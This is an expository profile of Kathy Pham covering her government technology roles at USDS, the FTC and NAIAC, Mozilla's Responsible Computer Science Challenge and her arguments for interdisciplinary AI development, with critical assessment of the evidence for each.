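# Kathy Pham on responsible computing, public-interest technology and AI

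## Her career and her work in the federal government

Kathy Pham is a computer scientist and product manager who has worked for technology companies, the US federal government, non-profits and universities. She argues that technology serves people better when social scientists, lawyers and the people it affects help build it from the start.

Four terms recur in accounts of her work. Public-interest technology is technical work in government, non-profits or universities that serves the public rather than mainly making a profit. Product management means deciding what a technology should do, for whom and in what order, and getting it built. Responsible computing means teaching and practising computing so that people consider its effects during design rather than after release. Trustworthy AI is AI that works as intended and whose makers looked for likely harms and reduced them before use. Definitions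 of trustworthy AI vary. The one closest to Pham's government work comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and lists qualities including reliability, safety, security, accountability, privacy protection and the control of harmful bias.

Pham earned two degrees in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in 2007 and 2009, according to Georgia Tech's *Kathy Pham*, and also studied at Supélec, a French engineering school. Most of her early jobs involved health data. At Harris Healthcare she worked on software that lets medical systems exchange records, as a consultant for IBM she built data warehouses with doctors, and at Google she worked on Google Health and Search. In late 2014 she left Google for the US Digital Service (USDS), a new technology team at the White House. After 2018 she taught a course on product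 management and society at Harvard and co-led Mozilla's Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which funded ethics teaching in computing degrees. She had returned to federal work by 2021, first at USDS and then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and in 2023 became executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). That autumn she moved to Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, and became its vice president of AI. She now runs Agents of Purpose, a lab concerned with what people should keep doing themselves as AI spreads, and teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School.

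Most of this comes from biographies that Pham or her employers supplied, and some are out of date. Shorenstein Center's *Kathy Pham*, from the Kennedy School's media and politics centre, still lists Workday as her current employer. Mind the Product's *Kathy Pham*, a conference speaker page, lists her as the current Head of AI at Revive, as does Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Harvard Kennedy School's *Kathy Pham* lists Revive among her past jobs. This last biography is probably the newest, since it alone mentions a book in progress and a framework, so she has most likely left Revive.

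### The US Digital Service

Accounts of the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) usually start with HealthCare.gov, the website on which Americans buy insurance under the 2010 health-care law. The site failed at its launch in October 2013, and a small group of engineers came in to repair it. According to the service's *Our mission*, the idea of a permanent team had existed since 2012, and the crisis gave its supporters a chance to create one. President Obama founded USDS in August 2014 and chose Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from the repair team, to lead it. USDS planned to hire ten people for three priorities: immigration, veterans' benefits and HealthCare.gov. When it put an application form online in January 2015, about 1,000 people applied.

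USDS recruited designers, engineers and product managers for short tours of duty, paired them with experienced civil servants, and sent the teams into agencies to work on particular services. It also aimed to change how the government buys technology, because agencies depended heavily on outside contractors.

Pham joined the U.S. Digital Service when it had about twelve members. In its interview *Kathy Pham*, she recalled that Dickerson pitched the idea to her at a conference for women in computing, and that she planned a short sabbatical from Google but stayed three and a half years. In 2015 the U.S. Digital Service introduced her to potential recruits as a health data expert on the team improving veterans' access to healthcare. Veterans faced a long and confusing process to get benefits, and the wider project aimed to give them a simpler website and a better way to file claims. She also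 contributed to the Precision Medicine Initiative, a 2015 programme to fit treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances, though public accounts of her career don't describe her tasks. Asked what she was proudest of, she named hiring people into government, the charters that set up teams at agencies, and groundwork for later healthcare projects, which concern building the organisation more than products for veterans.

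Pham served at USDS twice, which explains an apparent conflict in her dates. USDS says that she left in March 2018, a period of service covering only the Obama and first Trump administrations, while several biographies say that she served under three presidents. Civic Science Fellows' *Kathy Pham featured in U.S. Digital Services' series highlighting "boomerang" USDSers* (April 2021) reports that she had written about going back, and Georgia Tech lists her as a "Digital Service Expert" at USDS during her time at the FTC.

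In the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) interview, Pham gave two reasons why government needs its own technical staff. Agencies run services that the public uses directly, so they need people who know how to build them. Government also makes decisions about technology that bind private companies, and the people making those decisions need colleagues who understand the technology. The second reason is more ambitious because it gives engineers a role in policy as well as in fixing services, and it anticipates her later posts. USDS staff arrived with a reputation as outsiders who would fix government, but Pham said she would tell her younger self to expect to learn a great deal from long-serving officials.

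Years later, she returned to these points in *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, the policy scholar Don Moynihan's interview with her and Emily Tavoulareas, who co-founded the USDS team at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Pham's main lesson from HealthCare.gov was that policy and technology are "entangled", so a law that promises veterans healthcare or small firms a loan delivers neither if the software behind it fails. She added that a small group can bridge the gap between an agency's broken systems and its public purpose if the group has the right mix of skills, including design, procurement and data science as well as engineering.

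The two women also said that a USDS project began with a "discovery sprint", usually two weeks in which the team watched people use and run a service before proposing any changes. Team members then worked beside the agency's own engineers and contractors. In the women's account, the technology was often the easy part of the work, and backing from the agency's leaders mattered because they rarely heard from the people who knew most about a failing system. A USDS team could pass on what those people knew.

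Pham and Tavoulareas spent six years on an oral history of the United States Digital Service (USDS), which they published in 2025. Berkman Klein Center's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) announced it that June, with nearly 50 interviews, full transcripts and a timeline. Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) gives its span as 2009 to 2015. The history's main correction to the usual story is that, as Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* summarises the interviews, USDS grew out of years of earlier work across the government, and the HealthCare.gov rescue came late in that process. Someone who copied only the rescue, by bringing in star engineers during a crisis, would miss the network of officials and reformers who did that earlier work.

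The archive is good evidence of how the founders worked and what they believed they were doing, but weaker evidence that their methods improved services. Two founding members interviewed their colleagues, their account ends in 2015, and nobody compared the agencies that USDS entered with similar agencies that it did not. The official claims of effect are mostly counts and lists of projects. *10 years of the U.S. Digital Service* (2024) reports more than 30 partner agencies and cites work on veterans' services, help to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Direct File, a free online tax-filing service. Direct File worked, but the tax agency dropped it before the 2026 filing season.

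By the end of the Biden administration, USDS had over 200 technologists, according to Shorenstein Center's *Mina Hsiang, former Administrator of the United States Digital Service*. On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the "Department of Government Efficiency" associated with Elon Musk. Tavoulareas told Moynihan that the unit moved out from under the federal chief information officer and became a separate part of the president's office. He said its stated mission changed from improving services for the public to efficiency, cost-cutting and software modernisation, and that hiring now favoured engineers and developers, with much less room for designers and product managers. Pham said that many of the government's most talented technologists had left or been forced out, and that state and local governments had hired some of them.

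Tavoulareas acknowledged an awkward overlap between USDS and its successor, DOGE. Both started from the premise that government was failing the public, and some USDS staff had wanted the more powerful position that DOGE received. She still thinks outsiders are valuable because they do not share an institution's habits, though she admitted that this is uncomfortable to say after DOGE. The overlap also matters for Pham's case, because small teams, support from the top and direct access to an agency's systems make it easier to change things quickly, whatever the change is for. USDS differed from DOGE in its purpose and its mix of professions, and a new president could replace both of these on his first day.

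### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the federal regulator that protects consumers from deceptive or unfair business practices and polices unfair competition. It investigates companies, sues or settles with them, and writes some rules. Lina Khan, a competition lawyer, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025 and brought in more technical staff.

Pham became deputy chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the autumn of 2021. The Mozilla Foundation, her other employer, marked the appointment in *Mozilla Congratulates Kathy Pham on Federal Trade Commission Deputy Chief Technology Role* (2021). Some biographies call her deputy chief technologist instead, but the difference probably means nothing, because the FTC used both titles for her superior, Stephanie Nguyen. An FTC announcement calls Nguyen "Chief Technology Officer", while her FTC biography calls her "Chief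 Technologist". MeriTalk reported that Nguyen took over as acting chief in October 2021, when Erie Meyer left for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. All three women had worked at USDS, so by then the service was supplying regulators with staff as well as repairing websites.

To prove that a company deceived its customers, an agency's lawyers must show what the company promised and what its product does. They often need a technologist who can take the product apart to establish what it does. Nguyen, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), said her staff might test a company's claims about an AI product or examine whether automated systems for evaluating teachers harm their pay and tenure. Technologists would also follow changes in business models, such as shifts in digital advertising, and explain to the agency how these affect privacy and competition. That knowledge is useful in rule-making,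 where staff must describe a practice accurately before they can restrict it.

The FTC's main actions on AI and data between Pham's arrival and early 2023 were these:

- In November 2021 Khan announced an informal AI Strategy Group. Its outside experts, among them Meredith Whittaker and Amba Kak, were to work with the agency's technologists and policy staff, according to the FTC.
- In March 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built from them.
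- In June 2022 the agency sent Congress a report that warned against relying on AI to police harmful content online, because such tools can be inaccurate and biased and can encourage more surveillance.
- In August 2022 it opened a rule-making on "commercial surveillance", the collection and sale of personal data for profit, with questions on automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. It had issued no final rule when Khan left.
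- In November 2022 it held its yearly research conference on privacy. Wiley Connect's *PrivacyCon 2022* (2022) lists automated decision-making among the panel subjects, and Khan and Nguyen gave the opening remarks.
- In February 2023 it created an Office of Technology with its own staff and budget, under Nguyen.

The WW settlement is the best example of why a regulator might want engineers. An order to destroy an algorithm has little effect unless someone can work out which models a company trained on which data.

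None of this shows what Pham did. The documents on these actions name Khan, Nguyen or the AI advisers, and Pham appears mostly in biographies that give her title and the agency's mission but little about her tasks. Harvard Kennedy School calls her the first deputy chief technology officer "of Product and Engineering". That title suggests she worked on building tools and teams, but this is a guess. She also held other jobs at the time. *Kathy Pham*, Unfinished's speaker page for a New York conference, lists Mozilla and Harvard alongside the FTC. These sources don't justify crediting her with the agency's decisions or treating its record on AI as evidence for her ideas.

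In Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task*, an interview she gave later, while at Workday, Pham described the FTC as the enforcement part of American AI policy, alongside executive orders and NIST's guidance. She said legislation moves more slowly. She wanted people with technical knowledge to help officials write rules "rooted in some level of practice", the second of her two reasons for having technologists in government.

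### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs the Secretary of Commerce to set up NAIAC. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office on matters such as US competitiveness in AI, the workforce, research funding, legal rights and international cooperation. According to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, NIST provides management support. The committee also falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which is meant to let the public know about advisory committee meetings and take part in them. The committee cannot make rules or spend money on its proposals.

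The 26 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) came from companies, universities, unions and civil society, and first met in May 2022. They drafted the committee's first annual report in five working groups, with each member sitting on two, and presented it as the consensus of the full committee. Pham was not a member, but the committee thanks her in the report, among several dozen people whose support made the work possible (NAIAC, 2023).

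As executive director, Pham held a staff job based at NIST. Biographies call her the "inaugural" executive director, which is compatible with her arriving in 2023, months after the committee began its work. She told Tech Brew that part of the job was bringing different groups together and getting them to ask what AI can and cannot do. An executive director can influence a committee through its agenda, briefings and deadlines, but the members deliberate and vote. Members can also dissent from one another or go further than the group. Some of them added a joint statement to the first report. The research institute Data & Society republished the statement as *Member Perspective*, with a notice that the views belonged to neither the committee nor NIST. The 2023 recommendations are the members' advice, which Pham helped produce.

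That report, dated May 2023, set out 14 objectives and 24 actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. The central proposal on trustworthy AI was to promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms of an AI system at each stage of its life. The members also wanted a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the government and an AI leader in every agency. They asked for more money to enforce civil rights law against AI systems because few staff did this work. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) reported from the draft that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had one attorney for AI work in fiscal year 2022, though Congress funded 16 positions for the following year.

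Two groups of proposals reflect concerns that Pham shared. One was to fund sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it. The other was to train AI-skilled civil servants and bring in more technical talent for short periods, much as USDS had done. Pham was not necessarily responsible for including these proposals, since many people in Washington held similar views by 2023. The members left out one large subject, the use of AI in criminal justice, because the law reserved it for a separate subcommittee whose membership had only just received approval.

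The effect of the advice is hard to trace. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to a chief AI officer in each major agency, which matches one of the committee's recommendations. But the White House had many advisers, and the committee was partly endorsing plans already under way. For example, it recommended carrying out a plan for a national research computing resource that a separate federal task force had already finished.

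Pham left within the year. She told Tech Brew that Workday attracted her partly because its co-president, Sayan Chakraborty, talked about AI in a practical and honest way. Chakraborty sat on the committee she had served.

The committee continued without her, and remained in place after the administration that had appointed it left office. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump took office, members voted for a draft report to the new administration with ten priority areas, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). By the summer of 2026 there was little sign of activity. In July NIST had no meetings scheduled, but it was still taking nominations and expected that members might advise on the administration's AI Action Plan.

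NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported that the administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* shows eighteen terminations in 2025 but still lists NAIAC as a remaining committee. The statute probably protects it, since most of the committees the department closed were discretionary. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the House committee held a hearing in January 2026 to prepare for reauthorising that law, so Congress may still decide what NAIAC's purpose is.

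## Putting ethics into computer science degrees

After leaving USDS in 2018, Pham turned to how universities train engineers. *Want to fix big tech?* (2019), her essay for the business magazine Fast Company, opens with a question people in the industry ask each other: "Are you Eng or Non-Eng?" She argues that companies sort their staff into engineers and everyone else, both in hiring databases and in conversation. As a result, an engineer's opinion counts for more than that of a designer or someone trained in the humanities, and this ranking affects what the companies build. Engineers at Facebook and Google influence which news people read, while those at banks and insurers write the code that determines who gets a mortgage and what a policy costs.

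Pham wants to change the classes that a computing degree requires. According to the summary of her essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Want to fix big tech?* (2019), people who learn to code should also learn about ethics, the humanities and equity, which may make them better at predicting the unintended consequences of their work.

This argument has a gap, because the ranking exists in companies but the remedy is for universities. A company might favour its engineers because they are scarce and expensive to replace, whatever they studied. New classes would then teach engineers more without changing whose opinion counts. Pham gave part of an answer in Freund's *Kathy Pham, CS 07, MS CS 09*, a profile for Georgia Tech's alumni association. She said computer scientists lack the training to solve these problems by thinking harder among themselves, so a degree should teach them to recognise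 which other people they need. She also compared software to a car. Every small decision influences the design, and once the car is finished it is too late to ask what is wrong.

### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Pham was already helping to fund such classes when the essay appeared. In October 2018, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition offering up to $3.5 million to US colleges that put ethics into their undergraduate computing courses. The other three were Omidyar Network, funded by the founder of eBay; Schmidt Futures, funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, funded by the founder of craigslist.

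Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* (2018) describes the competition's two stages. Winners of the first would receive up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot a change to existing courses, such as adding an ethics exercise to every class meeting or bringing in teaching assistants from an ethics department. In the second stage, planned for summer 2020, awards of up to $200,000 would help the most promising projects spread. Outside judges would choose the winners using criteria that Mozilla and Omidyar Network had written together.

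Nineteen judges from universities, community groups and the technology industry deliberated for three weeks and picked 17 projects. Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* (2019) lists winners in 13 states, counting the District of Columbia as one. Their computing programmes ranged from 87 students to 3,650. Omidyar Network gave the more exact total of $2.47 million, an average of about $145,000 per project. Most winners must therefore have received close to the maximum, though Bowdoin College's *Bowdoin Selected for Pioneering Computer Science Ethics Challenge* (2019) reports an award of $113,000.

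That left about $1.03 million for the second stage, enough for five awards of the maximum size. The funders had awarded the full $3.5 million by April 2021, according to Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge*. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Ethics Lab & Dept. of Computer Science receive Mozilla grant* describes a second-stage grant for Georgetown to test its material with faculty at other universities, but doesn't give the amount. Santa Clara University took part in both stages. Mozilla's list of awardees combines the two stages, so it is unclear how the other awards were divided between them.

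Judging by announcements from the time, Pham is better described as a co-lead of the Challenge than as its founder, the role given in her Harvard Kennedy School biography. Mozilla called her a co-leader in both 2018 and 2019, and in 2019 it named Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network as the other. Omidyar Network also said it had incubated the Challenge. Pham may have set up Mozilla's side of the programme, which would explain the biography's wording.

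### How a class changes

Most of the winners proposed some form of embedded ethics, which means teaching ethics inside core technical courses, such as algorithms, instead of in a separate course. Paula Goldman, who ran the Omidyar Network team behind the Challenge, argued that an optional course leads students to see ethics as an afterthought. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, introductory students examined fairness through cake-cutting, the mathematical problem of dividing something so that each person accepts their share as fair. They then examined unfairness through an auction with biased rules. The students were still learning about algorithms, and they could check whether a given procedure was fair.

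Georgia Tech's *Ellen Zegura Receives Mozilla Grant to Teach Social Responsibility in Computing* describes two role-playing games paid for with a $150,000 award. In one, students act out an internal company discussion about the ethics of a product such as facial recognition. In the other, they hold a community meeting about whether to allow a technology such as self-driving cars into the area. Later scenarios covered self-driving buses and the use of AI to assess university applicants. The team wrote documents and talking points for the players, along with training materials so that teaching assistants could use the ideas in other courses. Students play the residents at the community meeting, so the game gives future engineers practice in hearing objections but doesn't give the public any say. Miami Dade College planned student projects for local non-profits and government agencies, which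 is closer to Pham's ideal.

*Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum* (Karoff, 2019) describes Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which was already running as a pilot. Barbara Grosz, the computer scientist who led it, paired computing faculty with doctoral students in philosophy to develop short units on ethical reasoning for existing courses. The Challenge paid to expand the free teaching materials. By late 2022 Harvard had made over 100 units for more than 40 courses, and the programme reached most undergraduate computing courses in any given term. The team had also begun to test having computing instructors lead well-developed units with a postdoctoral researcher's help. This could matter a good deal for other universities, since few can afford a philosopher for every programming class.

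The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, planned to have student "red teams" look for harm that students' projects might do to society. The term comes from military and security work, where a red team attacks its own side's plans or systems to find weaknesses. The university also planned peer discussions of how a technology might affect different groups, and training in ethics and equality for teaching assistants.

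The University at Buffalo spread ethics over four years. First-year students would discuss it in a seminar on how the internet works, second-year students would study responsible algorithms for real problems, and third-year students would study the ethics of machine learning. In the final year they would apply all this in a large project. The award was $150,000 for two years, according to the university's *Ethics in CS Education as a first principle and not an afterthought*. By late 2022 the faculty had written assignments for five existing courses. Although the programme was designed to embed ethics, it also produced separate courses. Buffalo had started one called Machine Learning and Society, and Colby College, Bowdoin's partner, now required a computing ethics course for its AI concentration.

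### The playbook and the later rounds

The winners met in London in October 2019 and planned an online handbook about how they had done the work. Mozilla Foundation listed the "digital service playbook" among the handbook's models, which suggests that Pham's time at USDS had some influence on the format. She edited the handbook with Atri Rudra, the computer scientist who led Buffalo's project, and it came out in 2021 as the *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*.

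Each entry explains why a topic matters, then gives the teaching team questions to consider, a checklist and examples from other teachers. Many topics are practical, such as which courses to change, how to handle a difficult conversation in class, and whether ethics teaching can help a department with accreditation. These are sensible choices because an instructor who wants to teach the subject may not know how to begin. At the launch, the Mozilla Foundation noted that US enrolment in computing degrees had risen by 300 percent between 2009 and 2019.

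The programme then became the Responsible Computing Challenge and expanded abroad. In August 2022 Mozilla announced that it would work in Kenya and India with help from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* gives the budget for the two countries as up to $1.2 million. The 2023 winners included eight Kenyan and nine Indian institutions. At the University of Nairobi, computing and philosophy staff would teach together in two courses, while Kisii University would redesign an AI course and teach it with people from industry. Individual grants in India were small, at up to $25,000.

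A second group of 15 US projects won awards in 2023, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla announces 15 new Responsible Computing Challenge awardees in the US*. These projects drew more on the humanities and on questions of race, disability and social justice. The University of Michigan, for instance, proposed to teach accessible computing through the history and culture of disabled people online. The Mellon Foundation, a large funder of the humanities, had joined by then, and its *Responsible Computer Science Challenge* describes the aim as supporting "justice-minded humanities approaches to ethical computing". According to *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025), the wider field had also moved away from teaching professional codes of conduct and risk management. Stacy Doore and co-author Rudra led winning projects in the Challenge,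 and another co-author, Robert Schnabel, was a judge.

The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and only Mozilla and Mellon support the current US round. They planned ten two-year grants for 2026 of up to $125,000 each, or $1.25 million at most, and took letters of intent between 3 November and 6 January. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* requires projects to involve local community organisations and release their materials under an open licence. An ethics course that is not integrated with the rest of the curriculum is ineligible. One suggested theme would link the study of speculative fiction with AI-generated media, a very different subject from the core algorithms class of 2018. Mozilla Foundation lists no awardees after 2023. It names Pham as an adviser to the programme.

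### Evidence that the teaching works

Mozilla mainly supports its claims of effect by counting students, but its counts conflict. After the first group of winners met in November 2022, Mozilla Foundation reported more than 100 classes and over 15,000 students. The same report credits Berkeley alone with 20,000. In 2023 Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing the 2023 US Responsible Computing Challenge judges* raised the total to over 50,000, but that summer Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge opens applications in India* repeated the figure of 15,000. Berkeley's large classes probably explain much of the difference. None of these totals measures how much the students learned.

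The most informative study in Mozilla's report comes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Researchers there taught first-year computing students about data collection, tracking, bias and privacy, and had them design and criticise realistic systems. All the students received the same basic content, but one group also took part in peer discussions throughout the course. Students were good at noticing that a technology might put people at risk because of their race or gender, and to some extent their age. They struggled to say who was responsible for those risks, what to do about biased designs and how to reduce the harm. In the longer term, they tended to remember and apply the ethics lessons closest to their own identity.

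Mozilla presents this as another argument for integrated ethics teaching. That is fair, but the result also shows a limit of the teaching these students had already received, since spotting a harm is much easier than fixing it. Mozilla's account doesn't give the number of students or the size of any difference between the groups, so it doesn't show how much the peer discussions helped.

At Bemidji State University, another winner, a panel of experts carried out more than 40 evaluations of teaching units, which provide some evidence about the quality of the materials but none about the students. The University of Colorado Boulder, also a winner, ran an interview study of an exercise called the "Black Mirror Writers Room", in which students imagine how a technology could go wrong, as in the television series. Its researchers also asked instructors for their views on ethics in computing classes.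 Most were in favour, but many met practical barriers and wanted support from their institutions, including colleagues to discuss ethics with.

There is better evidence that universities valued the projects enough to keep them. Northeastern hired two people permanently to continue its teaching and found internal money to extend it to campuses in California and the UK. Haverford College reorganised its core courses on data structures and algorithms. The University of Toronto and Stanford were among the universities that adopted or studied Harvard's model.

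In 2018 Pham hoped the Challenge would produce "a new wave of engineers" and, in the long term, change the culture of Silicon Valley. To test that, researchers would need to follow graduates into their jobs and compare those who took the classes with similar graduates who did not, to see whether they raise more concerns or design products differently. Mozilla's report describes no study of that kind.

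Even excellent teaching may also have only a weak effect at work, because a new engineer has a manager, a deadline and a target. If she refuses to build a harmful feature, the company can give the job to someone else. On this view, employers' incentives matter far more than coursework, and people who want better technology should work on regulation or on how companies reward their staff.

Supporters of the Challenge can partly answer this objection, because some of today's students will become the managers and founders who set the targets. Employers have also asked for this teaching. In 2018, 35 industry leaders signed an open letter that called for ethics in the core technical curriculum. Courses can also prepare students for conflict with an employer. The Mozilla Foundation's *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook* has an entry on what to tell students when a job conflicts with responsible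 computing. In July 2020, staff from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Samsung spoke to the Challenge's winners about how their companies support employees who raise ethical issues.

The objection still seems right about the first years of a career, when few engineers decide what their company builds. Signing a letter also requires very little of an industry leader. Coursework probably helps most where someone with authority already wants to hear about problems, because it trains people to find them. It complements regulation but is a poor substitute for it. Pham's later move to the FTC fits that view, since a regulator can make it expensive for a company to ignore the people who speak up.

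### Product Management and Society

Pham's own course at the Harvard Kennedy School, Product Management and Society, reaches a different group of students. It takes people with any level of experience, including none in software or design, and many students at a public policy school will never write code for a living. The school's course description lists equity, ethics and accessibility alongside the normal work of a product manager, such as setting a strategy, testing prototypes, choosing metrics and dealing with vendors. Practitioners also visit to talk about their own projects. The course's website, Product and Society, lists Marianne Bellotti, who spent three years rescuing old federal systems at USDS, as one of them.

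Pham and four of her former students and teaching assistants turned the course into a free guide, the Shorenstein Center's *Product Management and Society Playbook* (Greenberg, Joshi and colleagues). It was still a beta version when last updated in May 2024. Its nine main sections follow the life of a product, starting with defining the problem. The examples include California's child welfare system, national government websites in Latin America and the messaging company Slack. The team chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they are more useful for teaching it than for judging whether it works.

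Students consider social questions as part of ordinary tasks. A lesson on user research covers how to interview people, and Pham then asks her students whether they are going out into the community, and which parts of it. Before anyone builds a feature, the guide calls for a discovery sprint like those at USDS, but one that also examines the product's effects on society. A standard stakeholder exercise, which lists who does the work, who is accountable for it and who needs to be consulted, is also used to consider people who are affected by a product but never use it. The team should include members of the affected communities. Pham argued more broadly for mixed teams in a 2024 essay.

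Metrics are perhaps the clearest case. Greenberg and colleagues warn against "vanity metrics", such as the number of users or clicks, which can look impressive without showing whether a product helps anyone. Visits to a benefits website, for example, might rise because the form is so confusing that people have to come back. A product manager who instead counted completed claims and checked which groups of applicants gave up would be examining fairness as a routine part of the job.

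## Who should build AI, and the test of that view at Workday

In *At tech companies, let's share the reins*, an essay that the Berkman Klein Center dates to 1 February 2024, Pham asked companies to give professions other than engineering a part in building AI. The essay applied to AI her 2019 complaint about the divide between engineers and everyone else. She still wanted the humanities in computing degrees, but new courses take years to change an industry, and she now wanted companies to act sooner. She had joined Workday a few months earlier and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

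### The argument of the essay

Pham writes that the people building AI come overwhelmingly from computer science, software engineering and machine learning, though she gives no figures. She thinks it makes sense for programmers to write the code. But someone also has to decide what a model is for, choose between designs and anticipate what could go wrong, and she thinks those tasks need other skills.

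Pham notes that AI systems have invented facts, spread disinformation and produced sexist and racist output. In many of these cases, she says, engineers overlooked the problem, and people such as cognitive scientists and media theorists confronted it after release. She concludes that companies should bring in varied expertise before deployment instead of afterward.

This conclusion also assumes that people who can explain a harm afterwards could have predicted it, which is more plausible for some harms than for others. In Pham's example, an engineer wants to record gender as a Boolean, a variable with only two possible values. A lawyer or social scientist could point out the problem in a short conversation, which Pham thinks could prevent bias and the need for an audit later. It is much harder to foresee how millions of people will misuse a new chatbot, whoever is involved in building it.

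Her other example draws on her late father's work as a truck driver. She asks how many of the engineers trying to streamline the trucking industry have spoken to a trucker. Truckers know the job, as a hired expert might, but they also have to live with the result, which gives them a second reason to be heard. The essay doesn't separate these two reasons. The companies it holds up as models mostly rely on professionals and their own staff, so it explains more clearly how a lawyer might take part than how a trucker might.

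Pham also describes "harms of omission", which occur when nobody builds something useful. She mentions better cancer detection for people with darker skin as a goal AI developers could pursue. Instead, many companies build a system first and look for a purpose later. She contrasts this with Kiazi Bora, a Tanzanian app whose creators started with a problem, the lack of agricultural literacy among women in East Africa, and then built a chatbot to help.

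Pham's example of technology without a clear objective was the long context window, which let new models from OpenAI and Anthropic take in a large amount of text at once. The example is much less convincing now that AI agents use long contexts to work through large bodies of code and documents. She allowed that research without a clear goal isn't necessarily bad, but she objected to the money and energy it uses. Her case for clear objectives is stronger for a product aimed at a particular group of people than for a general capability whose uses nobody can list in advance.

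### The Ethical Tech Working Group

Pham had spent years trying to get different professions to work together. In 2017 she and Mary Gray, a Microsoft researcher who studies how technology changes everyday life, founded the Ethical Tech Working Group at the Berkman Klein Center. In their editorial for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue by the group's regular members, Green and Pham recall weekly meetings that began with each person saying what was on their mind about ethics and technology. Members often stopped one another to ask what a word meant, because it meant something different in their own field.

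The group presented its approach in short public talks in April 2018. Berkman Klein Center's *Honoring All Expertise* lists Pham among nine speakers, who also included a lawyer studying algorithms in criminal justice, an artist and designer, a political scientist, and a scholar of race and media. In Civic Tech Field Guide's *Ethical Tech Collective* (2022), the group says its members wanted to treat all disciplines as equals and find practical solutions for product teams. They also counted lived experience as expertise, which would include the truckers' experience.

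Pham later called the "language gap between disciplines" the biggest barrier she had seen to responsible technology. In All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, she defined "language" as each group's priorities, assumptions and shared knowledge. An ethics team may raise a concern that engineers cannot turn into a product change, and engineers may struggle to explain their own difficulties to the ethics team.

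This makes mixed teams look like more work than the essay suggests. Pham writes that talking to lawyers or social scientists "isn't a big ask" for engineers, and for the gender field she is probably right. But the working group met every week for about three years, and its members were volunteers who wanted to understand each other. A product team with a deadline has less time and perhaps less goodwill. Companies may therefore need to save this effort for the products that could do the most damage.

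### Expertise without power

A company can also consult its experts and then ignore their advice. Ben Green, a member of the working group, made this criticism most forcefully in the same journal issue. He calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless" and says it concentrates on individual engineers and design while companies shape it to suit their own interests. A firm can then use the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation without changing what it does. Pham co-signed the editorial that introduced Green's article, so she was willing to consider the criticism.

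Hateful anti-Muslim posts spread on Facebook in Myanmar before and after state-led violence displaced 700,000 Rohingya Muslims in 2017, and the company was slow to respond. In Georgia Tech Foundation's *Ethics in Tech*, Pham treats this as a perfect example of a platform that didn't fully understand a community it served. People who knew Myanmar could have supplied some of that understanding. But Green cites reporting that Facebook's leaders resisted strong measures against disinformation in the United States because they put business strategy first. If leaders already know about a problem and choose not to act, adding another expert to the team will make little difference.

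Pham recognised part of this problem in her essay, saying that companies' trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, remained "siloed and splintered". She later proposed placing "champions" for responsible technology inside product teams, as some companies already do for security. Product teams would help shape the ethical concepts, and the specialists would take part in product decisions. A champion would hear about a design early, while it is still easy to change. But the champion may answer to the same manager who wants to ship the product, so the company would also need someone outside the team who can stop a release.

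The essay offers two companies as examples to follow. Airbnb gave Laura Murphy, a legal and civil rights expert, a central role in fighting discrimination in its product features. Salesforce, which sells business software, set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 that draws on executives, frontline employees and outside experts. Pham says the office was ready when AI took off. She discloses that she sat on its first advisory board, so she is partly judging something she helped with.

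Paula Goldman, who led Omidyar Network's work on the computing challenge, now runs that office. Workday's *Why AI's Future Depends on Humanity*, an account of a podcast she recorded with Pham, describes a design principle called "mindful friction". For example, when a marketer selects customers by demographic traits, the software requires a conscious choice before they can proceed. This is a good example of turning an ethical concern into a feature that engineers can build. However, it leaves the final choice to the marketer, who may have a commercial reason to continue.

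Pham has since suggested a more ambitious way to share control, by letting other experts build AI themselves. In Workday's *Unleashing Humanity's Edge in the Age of AI*, a conversation with the robotics researcher Kate Darling, she said the term "AI builder" should cover interface designers and doctors as well as computer scientists. She thought a doctor could probably create an AI assistant for a hospital with a little help, though larger systems would still need developers. Building their own tools would give doctors more influence than a seat on an advisory board, but a doctor working alone may miss a security flaw that an engineer would notice.

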